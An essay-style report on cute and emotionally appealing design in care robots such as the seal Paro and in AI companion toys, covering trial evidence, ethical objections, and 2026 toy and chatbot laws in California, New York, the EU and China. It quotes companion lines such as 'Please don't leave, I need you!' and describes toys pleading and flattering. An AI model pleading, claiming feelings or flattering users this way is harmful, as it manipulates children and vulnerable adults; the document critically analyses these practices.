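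Shibata built a robot dog and a robot cat as well as a robot seal, Paro. People expected the dog and cat to purr, lick or play fetch, which they could not always do (Cosmos, *Pleased to meet you*). Most people don't know how a baby seal behaves, so Paro disappoints them less.

Shibata and Sabanovic (2008) describe how Paro works. It has sensors for light, sound and balance, and a touch sensor between its hard skeleton and its fur. It can move its neck, its flippers and each eyelid separately. Its behaviour depends on what it senses, on internal states that stand in for moods, and on the time of day. When someone strokes it or speaks to it, it may tilt its head, blink, wave its flippers or coo. It also learns its name, and its gestures become more affectionate with use.

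Parts of Paro's design imitate a human baby. Shibata chose a weight of 2.7 kilograms so that holding Paro would feel like holding a baby or a pet, and wrote that this helps women recall bringing up children. The robot is warm, and its battery charger looks like a baby's dummy. Shibata also wanted it to "inspire affection and be difficult to tire of". The same aim would suit a company charging a monthly fee for a toy.

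### Twenty-eight care homes

In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) report what was up to that time the largest trial of Paro, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomised whole homes rather than individuals so that residents would not come across another group's treatment. In nine homes, 138 residents received Paro; in ten, 140 received the same seal with its robotic functions switched off; and in the other nine, 137 had only their usual care.

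Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave the resident the seal with a short scripted introduction, left them alone with it for 15 minutes, and collected it afterwards. In earlier trials somebody had stayed to encourage the residents, which made it hard to tell the effect of the robot from that of human company.

The team filmed residents before the trial, in weeks 1, 5 and 10, and again five weeks after the sessions ended. Trained coders timed how long each person looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed pleasure, anger or agitation. Care staff filled in a questionnaire about agitation.

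Residents looked at the working seal much more than at the switched-off one (effect size 0.61) and talked to it a little more (0.29). Effect sizes here are differences between two groups in standard deviations, and the researchers counted 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. The differences in mood and agitation were smaller. The table gives the trial's main results for both after ten weeks of sessions, as scored from the videos. Positive numbers favour the treatment named first, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

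| | Paro against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care | Paro against switched-off seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pleasure | 1.12* | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Less time with a neutral expression | 3.09* | 3.58* | −0.50 |
| Less agitation | 3.33* | 2.05 | 1.28 |

The significant differences in the table had effect sizes of only 0.12 to 0.20. Agitation did not differ between the groups on the staff questionnaire, though many staff did not complete it.

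Paro's novelty also wore off. In a separate week-by-week analysis, the robot's effect size for pleasure compared with usual care fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.60 in the fifth and 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, no benefit remained.

In weeks 1 and 5, residents with Paro showed more anger than those with usual care. The videos suggested they were not angry at the seal. Some disliked having an activity interrupted or seeing other residents handle the robot, and some were upset when the assistant took it away. Only a few people were involved, but Moyle and colleagues consider anger a possible side effect.

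### The same seal, switched off

The switched-off seal had the same face and fur as the working one, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the movements, sounds and responses. These clearly made residents look at the seal and talk to it more, but the trial could not show that they also improved mood or reduced agitation after ten weeks.

That doesn't prove the two seals were equally good. The switched-off seal's estimated effect on pleasure was less than a third of Paro's, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for the switched-off seal to a fairly large one for Paro. In the first week, Paro produced significantly more pleasure than the switched-off seal.

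The trial also cannot show whether cuteness helped, because both seals were cute. The usual-care group had nothing to hold and no visits from a research assistant, so even a plain cushion might have done some good. Testing cuteness would have required a fourth group with a cushion of the same weight and softness.

Two small studies from 2004 also compared robots with simpler toys. According to *Designing Socially Assistive Robots for Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementia Patients*, a robot cat reduced agitation among 19 nursing-home residents about as much as a plush cat. Sony's AIBO, which has no fur, made 13 patients more sociable, but so did a furry toy dog with simple puppy-like behaviour. The therapist had to prompt patients less often to play with the toy dog.

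If a soft toy provides most of the benefit, price matters. Paro costs about £5,000, according to *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, which adds that older people in the United Kingdom seem to prefer a cheaper range of robot cats and dogs called Joy for All. Using data from the Australian trial, *The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal* (2018) estimates that Paro cost $50.47 more per resident than usual care, and the switched-off seal $37.26 more. Each one-point reduction in agitation on the staff questionnaire, relative to usual care, cost $13.01 with Paro and $12.85 with the switched-off seal.

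Dividing the cost per resident by the cost per point gives an improvement of about 3.9 points for Paro and 2.9 for the switched-off seal, on a scale from 14 to 70. Neither improvement was statistically significant. If Paro's true effect were only one point, that point would cost about $50. The similar costs per point are therefore weak evidence of which seal is better value.

### Newer trials and reviews

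*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials of care robots with 2,476 participants, including children as well as older people. About a third of the trials used Paro. Only one of the seven pooled outcomes showed a statistically significant benefit, a reduction in neuropsychiatric symptoms such as anxiety and agitation (effect size 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.84). The estimates for the other outcomes, including depression, quality of life and agitation, favoured the robots but could easily be due to chance.

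The significant result rested on six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. In one of those five, by Petersen and colleagues, a table seems to show anxiety rising with Paro, but the conclusion reports a decrease. Kim and Jeon assumed that the conclusion was right. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low for this outcome and very low for the other six, and conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use of care robots.

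Earlier reviews were more favourable. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found less agitation and better mood, but no change in depression or quality of life. Kim and Jeon used a stricter statistical method that widens the margins of error to account for the small number of trials.

Results for particular outcomes are also mixed. *Pharmacological and Non-Pharmacological Interventions to Improve Sleep in People with Cognitive Impairment* found that Paro improved sleep at night in only one of four trials. *Systematic review of the efficacy of pharmacological and non-pharmacological interventions* reported that quality of life improved in one trial of Paro and declined in another.

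A Japanese trial tested whether Paro helps when staff do little more than put it on a table. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, analysed 85 group-home residents, who shared the robot in groups of four or five. Some had one hour-long session a week for a month, and others had three a week. Staff in the homes with more sessions reported a fall in the burden of care that was 3.3 points larger on a scale from 0 to 60. The residents' symptoms also fell more, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068).

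The trial had no group without Paro, and the pandemic stopped it early, with far fewer people than the 147 planned. The care workers who scored the burden presumably knew how often Paro was used. Shibata, a co-author, is technical director of the company Intelligent System, though he took no part in collecting or analysing the data. The evidence is therefore weak, but it raises the possibility that Paro does more for staff than for residents.

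### Is the comfort a mistake?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the aged-care consultant Linda Sparrow argue in *In the hands of machines* (2006) that robot companions would be wrong even if they made people happy. They reason that robots cannot care about anyone, so people who feel loved by a robot must be deluded, consciously or not.

Sparrow and Sparrow give two reasons why the delusion matters. The less important is that people have a duty to see the world as it is. The pair put more weight on the fact that most people want actual love and friendship, not just the belief that they have them. They compare this to Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that offers a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to live in it, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel. If so, a resident who is happy because she thinks Paro is glad to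 see her is no better off. Someone who gives her the robot to create that belief is also using her as an object, even if the aim is to make her happy.

In a footnote, they concede that people might enjoy a robot without any delusion. They compare this to enjoying an interesting view from the window, which is pleasant but a poor substitute for human contact. They also doubt that the pleasure would last, and the decline over ten weeks in the Australian trial supports that doubt. But the concession considerably weakens their case against Paro, since nobody thinks it wrong to give a resident a room with an interesting view.

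Much therefore depends on what residents believe. Healthy adults can like Paro while knowing it is a robot. Visitors to exhibitions in seven countries heard an explanation of the robot before they touched it, and still tended to call it cute and want to stroke it. People with dementia may be different. The researcher Wei Qi Koh says in AusDoc's *'Are we deliberately deceiving patients?'* that when a robot pet's battery ran out, some people thought it had died. Believing that a robot pet is alive can cause grief as well as comfort.

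The trials offer only indirect evidence on whether Paro's benefit depends on people mistakenly believing the seal is alive. If it does, people with severe dementia might gain most, because they are probably the most likely to believe this. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* summarises a further analysis of the Australian trial, in which residents with milder impairment gained more. However, a Norwegian trial found better quality of life only among those with severe dementia. Neither result settles the question, because severe dementia can also make people less responsive to everything.

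The switched-off seal is more informative because it reduced neutral expressions about as much as Paro did, even though it could not greet anyone or respond to a caress. Some of the effect may come simply from having something soft to stroke, which could comfort residents even if they knew the seal didn't love them. But residents might also have thought the motionless seal was asleep, and the researchers did not report asking whether they did.

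### The urge to nurture

The psychologist Sherry Turkle has a different objection. In *Alone Together* (2011), she argues that robots like Paro exploit people's urge to nurture. When people look after something, they become attached to it and start to feel that it cares about them in return. Turkle describes an elderly woman who was upset about a rift with her son. The woman thought Paro was sad too, so she stroked and consoled it. She needed someone to understand her trouble, which the robot could not do.

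This objection holds even if no one thinks Paro is alive, because a person can know that it is a machine and still feel drawn to it by its eyes and weight. Shibata's dummy-shaped charger and his remarks about child-rearing suggest that he wanted people to feel this way. Kismet's sad face worked similarly.

Turkle's defenders and critics can agree about this mechanism but disagree about whether it harms anyone. Care-home residents spend much of their time receiving help, and may enjoy having something to look after. Talking to the seal may have made it easier for the woman in Turkle's story to express her sadness. This would be good for her if she would otherwise have sat alone, but bad if a nurse saw her with Paro and decided she needed no visitor.

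The alternatives to Paro matter for both objections. Moyle and colleagues point out that doctors commonly prescribe psychotropic drugs first for agitation in dementia, despite their side effects and doubtful benefits. In one study of group sessions with Paro, residents with severe dementia used less of this medication. Being mistaken about a robot seal seems less harmful than being heavily sedated, though the evidence that Paro replaces drugs is limited.

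*The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) notes that human carers also sometimes deceive people with dementia, to limit distress or get necessary care done. This doesn't justify every deception by a robot, but it means removing Paro would not free residents from deception.

Sparrow and Sparrow would reply that "a robot or nothing" is a misleading choice, because society could pay for more human care. They are right about long-term policy. But on an afternoon when every nurse is busy, the alternative to the robot may be nothing. When they had no seal, most residents in the Australian trial spent their time sitting, lying down, walking aimlessly or sleeping.

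### Who gains from a calm resident?

Using Paro could be manipulative even if it did good, since people can manipulate someone for her own benefit. But the trials show that the cues found in commercial toys can sometimes benefit the person who responds to them. This may require that whoever chooses the cues gains nothing from that person's dependence. In the Australian trial, the assistant took the seal away after 15 minutes, and nobody earned more if a resident wanted to keep it. Bondu's maker, by contrast, sells a subscription and so could gain from a user's dependence.

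Care homes do not fully meet this condition. A home may gain nothing from a resident's love for the seal itself, but it saves staff time if she calls for a nurse less often. Sparrow and Sparrow cite figures showing that staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs. A home could use robots to give residents more attention with the same staff, or to look after the same residents with fewer staff. Sparrow and Sparrow expect financial pressure to lead homes to cut staff, whatever the robots' designers intend. They also warn against replacing cleaners, who provide much of the human contact some residents get.

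Agitation is a risky measure of success because a resident may be shouting from pain, or because she needs the toilet or wants company. If stroking a seal quiets her, her score improves and the staff have an easier shift, but her need may remain. The Japanese trial's clearest result was a lighter burden on staff. Inoue and colleagues suggest that less burdened carers may be kinder and more patient, but a manager may instead conclude that the home needs fewer carers.

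In the Australian trial, Paro cost more than usual care, so a home that bought it to save money would have to cut spending elsewhere, most obviously on wages. Moyle and colleagues say Paro should not replace staff time, and recommend it for when staff are busy anyway. Neither their trial nor the Japanese one reports how much time staff spent with residents, so neither can show whether homes would follow this advice.

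Sparrow and Sparrow propose that a representative group of older people question roboticists and their critics at length and then vote, with more human care as one of the options. A care home could also record how many minutes staff spend with each resident before and after it buys Paro. If that time fell, the home would be benefiting from residents' attachment to Paro much as a toy company benefits from a child's attachment to a toy.

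## What do laws and standards say about cute and childlike design?

The AI toy bans that California and New York passed in 2026 apply only to toys that can hold a conversation, so they would not affect the robot seal Paro, which cannot talk. Neither ban mentions big eyes, a high voice or any other cuteness cue, nor does New York's separate law on how chatbots may treat children. The European Union prohibits some kinds of manipulation regardless of how the product looks, but only where significant harm is likely.

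### California's toy ban

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867, California's ban on toys that include a companion chatbot, on September 10, 2026. Nobody may make, sell or exchange such a toy, keep one with the intention of selling it, or offer one to a retailer (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). Ordinary California laws take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them, and this ban expires on January 1, 2031, which gives the four-year moratorium announced in the California State Senate's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*.

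The ban's final wording defines a toy as any physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. An earlier version covered products "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for children under 18. Legislators lowered the age but added marketing to the definition, which makes it harder for companies to avoid the ban through their choice of age label. An online listing that promotes a product for three-year-olds can be enough to make it a toy, even if its age setting is 16 to 18.

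The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet people's social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and by being able to "sustain a relationship" over several interactions. The phrase "anthropomorphic features" is the definition's closest reference to appearance, and it might cover a calm adult voice as well as a cute face.

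It's unclear whether a toy has to remember a child to "sustain a relationship". The word "including" could also mean that a relationship is just one example of how a chatbot meets social needs. In that case, the ban could still cover a toy that comforts a child without remembering the child later.

The definition has three exemptions:

- bots used only for customer service, a business's own operations, research or technical assistance
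- video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor generate outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses" in the user

A childlike voice might matter legally only under the exemption for voice assistants. A company could claim the exemption more easily for a children's talking speaker with a flat voice than for one that giggled like a toddler. A plea such as "please don't go" would be an even clearer emotional output.

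Many cute products fall outside the ban, and a toy can have a full set of baby-schema features and still be legal. A cartoon puppy that looks sad when a player refuses a purchase is not a physical product. Casio's furry robot Moflin makes small noises but doesn't converse. Furby followed a fixed program and didn't adapt its answers to what a child said.

California leaves enforcement of the ban to lawsuits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) explains that a person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A family whose child loves the toy may have trouble showing an injury and may not want to sue.

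Newsom also signed SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots more broadly. According to CalMatters (2026), from July 2027 operators must assess the risks to minors from a chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" before releasing a new or substantially modified version. They must also submit to independent child-safety audits. CalMatters adds that the law imposes time limits for minors.

In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes California's approach as barring emotionally manipulative behaviours. That could cover a plea from a chatbot. Someone assessing a chatbot's "design" might also consider a babyish voice or face, but would have to connect it to one of the harms the law covers.

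### New York's toy ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's ban on AI chatbot toys on November 24, 2026. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) identifies the signed bill as S9408A. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bans making, exchanging, distributing, selling or holding for sale any "chatbot toy" in the state. The ban takes effect on February 22, 2027, the 90th day after signing, and expires five years later.

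The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day for each violation and does not have to prove that anyone was injured. Hughes (2026) reports in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that the ban applies to online and physical shops, but the enforcement clause mentions only an "operator", meaning someone who operates or provides an AI companion in a toy. A court may have to decide whether a shop "provides" the companion by selling the toy.

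The ban takes its two main definitions from other laws. The first is the federal definition of a children's toy. According to govinfo, the US government's publishing site, this is a consumer product "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for a child of 12 or younger to use in play. The definition is narrower than California's in both age and wording. For example, a plush alien truly intended for 14-year-olds would be a toy in California but not in New York.

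A 13+ label alone may not exempt a product from New York's ban. Under federal rules on the related term "children's product", a manufacturer's label counts only if it is reasonable (Federal Register, 2010). An investigator would have good reason to doubt a 13+ label on a toy whose advertisements show four-year-olds hugging it.

The other borrowed definition, that of an "AI companion", leaves a larger gap. A chatbot toy must contain an AI companion, which under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) simulates a sustained human or human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these conditions with "and", so a toy that fails any one of them does not contain an AI companion.

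This definition doesn't include a pleading voice or a frightened face, even though the governor's office cited tests in which toys acted upset when a child had to leave. Miko 3 pleaded with PIRG's testers but seemed to have no memory outside its special chat mode, so its maker could argue that a version without that mode is not a companion. A company could also remove a toy's memory to avoid the definition while keeping its big eyes, high voice and sad goodbyes.

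The ban covers making and selling toys, but not owning them. It does not mention subscriptions for toys that families already have, so a Bondu bought at Christmas could presumably keep talking after February. Another law sets New York's rules on what the toy may say to a child.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

Hochul signed that law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. LaCasse identifies the signed version as S9051B in the Senate and A10379C in the Assembly. The title of its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), begins with the same words as the toy ban's but then refers to AI companion features considered unsafe for minors. Both bills add an "Article 48" to the same code, so they are easiest to tell apart by number.

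This law applies to any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The system does not need a memory, so a toy without one that the toy ban doesn't cover can still fall under this law. The "unsafe AI companion features" are listed below, with examples from products and experiments where they fit.

| Item | Unsafe feature | Example |
|---|---|---|
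| a | Suggesting that it is human, alive or feels human emotions | "I would feel very sad if you went away" |
| b | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | "I'm real as your friend" |
| c | Offering personal opinions or emotional appeals | "Please don't leave, I need you!" |
| d | Flattery or sycophancy | Excessive praise for an ordinary question |
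| e | Raising the user's emotions without being asked | An unprompted "Are you lonely today?" |
| f | Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | Mentioning last week's quarrel with a friend |
| g | Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Claiming to be a real baby dinosaur |
| h | Any further feature that the attorney general adds by regulation | None listed in the law |
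| i | Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or harmful use of drugs or alcohol | |
| j | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | "Don't tell your parents" |
| k | Putting engagement above its own safety guardrails | |
| l | Sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material | |

Item (c) explicitly covers emotional appeals, whether or not the user prompted them, so Miko 3's maker could not defend the line about sadness by saying that a tester had asked how the robot would feel. The line also falls under item (a) because it suggests that the robot has human emotions.

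A plea can fall under several of the twelve items, nine of which concern outputs that the system generates. The list does not mention appearance, voice pitch or apparent age. A robot that looked like a baby and said "I am a machine and I have no feelings" in a high-pitched voice would comply with items (a) and (g), no matter how endearing children found it.

Some cuteness cues could still count as outputs. The law's definition of generative AI covers images, video and audio as well as text, so a frightened face that software generates on a screen might count as an emotional appeal. Moulded plastic eyes are much harder to describe as an output.

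A chatbot that introduces itself as a six-year-old boy would probably conflict with item (a) because it suggests that it is a human character. Item (a) covers such claims even when the character is fictional. It applies equally to a chatbot that claims to be a middle-aged teacher, so it doesn't single out childlike personas.

Under item (g), the test for deception is whether outputs tend to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". So a company could not defend a talking toy dinosaur by showing that most ten-year-olds know it is a machine.

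In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Gluck says several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She questions where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Under item (c), even a toy's harmless answer that its favourite number is seven seems to count as a personal opinion.

#### Adding features by regulation

Item (h) lets the attorney general add features to the list by regulation if they simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or if they are deceptive to minors. The attorney general could in principle use either ground to add cuteness cues without a new vote in the legislature.

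A regulation on babyish looks would probably have to rely on the law's companionship provision, because the law defines deception in terms of outputs. A manufacturer could reply that a round head doesn't simulate anything, since dolls have had round heads for centuries. A childlike voice might be easier to regulate because the system generates it during the conversation. The attorney general would have the strongest case against a combination of features, such as a face that starts to cry when a child says goodbye.

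#### Adults and age checks

The law protects people under 18, but it also affects adults. An operator may provide unsafe features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and does not know the user to be a minor, so an operator that has not checked cannot use ignorance of the user's age as a defence.

Until the attorney general issues detailed rules, an operator can accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. The operator must offer more than one way to check age, including one that does not require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must normally delete the information immediately after the check. The law allows a companion to plead with users who have passed the check as adults.

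The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with refunds, damages, the company's profits from the violation, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

An earlier New York law also gives adults some protection. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires companions to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Neither requirement prevents a companion from being cute or asking its user to stay.

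### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Two prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and Article 5(1)(b), could cover a pleading robot. Neither depends on whether a product is a toy or a companion. Both have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks either one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

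1. **Technique.** The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. According to the Act's preamble, a technique can qualify even if people notice it, as long as they can still be deceived or cannot resist it.
2. **Distortion.** The technique aims to distort a person's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
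3. **Decision.** The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. **Harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

This is close to the definition of manipulation used earlier, but it also requires harm. An investigator would have to show that a plea to stay impaired the person's judgement and led to a harmful choice. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a plea produced a few extra seconds of chat, which is hardly significant harm.

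Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can count as "purposefully" manipulative if it learned manipulative techniques in training, even if its provider never intended this. The word therefore does not necessarily protect a company whose language model produced the plea without anyone asking for it. A company that took proper precautions against the behaviour would have a better defence.

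Article 5(1)(b) applies when an AI system exploits people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The system must also aim to materially distort their behaviour or have that effect, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), the provision has no conditions about technique or informed decisions, so it suits cases involving children and people with dementia, who may be unable to make an informed decision. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, so a lonely 40-year-old would usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

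One example of a prohibited product in the Commission's guidelines is an AI toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, in return for digital rewards. The guidelines also warn that systems that simulate human emotions can foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they engage. They mention companion apps that make users emotionally dependent as a possible source of serious psychological harm.

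These examples mostly concern what a system does. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. However, Article 5 is not limited to words. If researchers showed that a babyish face made children behave in ways that seriously harmed them, a regulator could try to apply Article 5(1)(b) to the face. The regulator would first have to show that the face was part of the AI system, rather than just its packaging.

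According to the Act's preamble, harm may build up over time. A child who stays up with a robot once has probably not suffered significant harm, but months of lost sleep could qualify. The regulator would then need evidence that the robot caused the sleep loss.

The EU has also replaced its general toy safety rules with the Toy Safety Regulation, which entered into force in January 2026 but will not apply until August 2030. The regulation treats children's mental health as part of toy safety, so manufacturers will have to consider psychological risks before selling connected toys, but it does not limit how cute a toy may be.

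### China and the US Congress

In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on AI services that simulate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft would ban providers from designing services with the goal of replacing people's social contacts, controlling their minds or inducing dependence. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

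The Chinese draft would also require providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way out and to stop promptly when a user asks to leave. A robot that answered "goodbye" with "please don't go" and kept talking would seem to break this rule, whether or not it looked cute. Final rules can differ from a draft, so these provisions show what the regulator wanted rather than what companies must do.

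In the United States, most legislative activity has been in the states. LaCasse counted 12 states with some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a Maryland bill to regulate AI toys died and that a federal bill had been introduced. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a broader federal proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

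A year later, the Associated Press report carried by ABC News described Congress as doing little to regulate AI and noted that President Trump had warned states against regulating it. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

Sexual content involving childlike characters falls under separate criminal laws, which in some countries, including the United Kingdom, cover drawings and computer-generated images as well as photographs.

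### Voluntary standards

Some voluntary standards address emotional design more directly than the laws do. Experts convened by two British research councils in 2010 drew up five Principles of Robotics. Under the fourth, designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's "machine nature should be transparent".

The commentary on that principle accepts that robot toys can give pleasure and comfort. But it warns that once someone is attached to a toy, the manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs or desires that cost the family more money. The commentary appeared long before toys such as Bondu came with subscriptions. Under the principle, a robot could be cute but could not say it is sad because its free trial is ending.

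BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots first published in 2016, treats ethical problems much like physical hazards such as sharp edges. Designers identify each hazard, estimate its risk and try to reduce it. The hazards include deception and anthropomorphism, and the guide advises designers to avoid making robots humanlike unnecessarily. A designer following this advice might question whether a delivery robot needs eyes, but a robot seal could be extremely cute without being unnecessarily humanlike.

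IEEE 7014, a standard which an international engineering association published in 2024, covers "emulated empathy", meaning systems that detect, respond to or simulate emotions. This definition fits Miko 3's sad reply very well but fits a silent robot with large eyes less well, unless the robot also detects its user's mood or simulates a mood of its own.

Nobody can fine a company just for ignoring these documents, but a buyer could write them into a contract, or a court could use them as evidence of what a careful designer would have done.

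### Four desk robots under the rules

The desk robot described earlier comes in four versions, with a plain or a cute body and with or without the line "please don't go". Suppose all four use a language model, remember their users, and ask unprompted questions about their feelings and personal lives. Suppose also that a company sells them either as toys for eight-year-olds or as desk companions for adults. The table shows how Article 5 of the EU's AI Act and the American rules, once in force, would treat them. Each row covers both the plain and the cute body.

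| Use and response to a goodbye | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, silent | Banned | Banned | Allowed unless it exploits children and significant harm is likely |
| Toy, with the line | Banned | Banned, and the line is an unsafe feature | Same test, but the line makes exploitation easier to argue |
| Adult's companion, silent | Allowed | Allowed after an age check | Allowed unless it manipulates or exploits its user and significant harm is likely |
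| Adult's companion, with the line | Allowed | Allowed after an age check | Same test, but the line makes manipulation easier to argue |

California and New York ban all four toys because of their conversation and memory. Removing the plea or replacing the cute body with the grey box would not make any of them legal. But the cute body could matter when a court first decides whether the product is a toy. A company might persuade a court that a grey box for practising French is for learning rather than play, but it would have more trouble arguing this about a round-headed robot that children cuddle in the advertisements.

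New York requires an age check for adults even with the silent versions, because it also treats using personal information from earlier sessions and asking unprompted emotional questions as unsafe features. It also requires the companion to remind its owner that it is not human. California requires such a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and few adults would mistake either body for a person. Both states require a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts.

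If the company removed the robot's memory and its questions about feelings, New York's toy ban would no longer apply to any of the four toys, because none would contain an AI companion as the state defines it. The two pleading toys would still break the law on unsafe features. The two that don't plead could be sold if they avoided the other features listed in that law, and the company would not have to change the cute one's eyes or voice. In California, all four might remain illegal, depending on how a court interpreted "sustain a relationship".

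## Would a design standard or a ban be justified?

A legislature could go further than California and New York by regulating big eyes, childlike voices or pleas directly. The case for restricting any such cue has four premises:

1. The cue changes what people do.
2. It does this by bypassing, misleading or improperly pressing their judgement.
3. The result harms them.
4. A rule against the cue would prevent more harm than it causes.

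All four have to be true of the same cue. Evidence that pleas keep adults chatting, combined with evidence that children love plush toys, does not make a case against either pleas or plush toys.

### Does the cue change behaviour?

Pleas do change behaviour, as the experiments with the robot Nao and the chatbot Jessie showed. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) describes another experiment, in which Nao tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. The line "it would make me happy if you used my guess" influenced people significantly more than an appeal to the robot's computer vision.

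The evidence on cute looks is weaker, and the effect can go either way. A cute drawing made students readier to try a scorpion lollipop, but cute packaging put people off vegetable juice, and the toddler-like doll Cayla could not get children to disobey. These mixed results are a serious problem for any general rule about looks, because lawmakers would have to assume that cuteness pushes people in one direction. Companies presumably pay for cute design because it benefits them, but the benefit may simply be that customers enjoy it.

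### Is cuteness a dark pattern?

Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued that cuteness in home robots is a dark pattern because it favours short-term rewards over long-term decisions, takes away some of the user's conscious control, and stirs up feelings so that companies can collect data about those feelings.

The earlier article helps explain the first reason. It notes that cute products have instant appeal and that some studies link cuteness to impulse buying, but that the appeal soon fades. It cites Jonathan Chapman's comparison of a cute object to a film that keeps repeating a brilliant opening line. If this is right, cuteness is better at selling a robot than at keeping its owner attached for years. A right to return the robot within a month would deal with much of the problem without requiring a redesign of its face.

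For the second reason, Lacey and Caudwell borrow Turkle's idea that some machines push people's "Darwinian buttons". A robot that looks weak seems to need protection, and people respond before they have thought about it. But they can still decide whether to act on that first feeling. In one study, a researcher asked people to hit the robot Pepper with a mallet. Several of them thought of a child, and nearly everyone hit it anyway.

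The third reason is the most promising. The Conversation cites the digital media scholar Luke Stark, who argues that people guard their privacy less when they feel warmly towards a device. Lacey and Caudwell add that buyers could find little information about what they were agreeing to in a contract. However, there is still no comparison between a cute robot and a plain one with the same camera.

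On the hidden-influence account of manipulation, a design feature that everyone can see may still be manipulative if its effect is hidden. This limits an obvious reply to all three reasons, which is that people can't miss a robot's enormous eyes the way they overlook a pre-ticked box. The reply works only for people who know how the eyes affect them.

An experiment could test whether a notice would be enough by telling half of a robot's users why it has cute eyes. If those users then became as guarded as the owners of a plain robot, the eyes' effect had depended on users not knowing their purpose, and a notice would solve the problem. If nothing changed, a notice would be useless, but that alone wouldn't prove the eyes were manipulative. People who know exactly how a film score makes them cry still cry, and they choose to see the film.

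The second premise is therefore plausible for cute looks only when they mislead people about something important, such as a robot's abilities or what it does with recordings. The premise is much easier to defend for pleas, which can both mislead and pressure people.

### Four levels of deception

Babel and colleagues try to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable humanlike design. They sort machines by what each machine's words, appearance and behaviour convey about it.

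| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When they might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | Routine machines |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "I am just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2 | Goals of its own, with no such reminder | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Where there is a strong reason, such as health or learning |
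| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | A companion that says it misses its user | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

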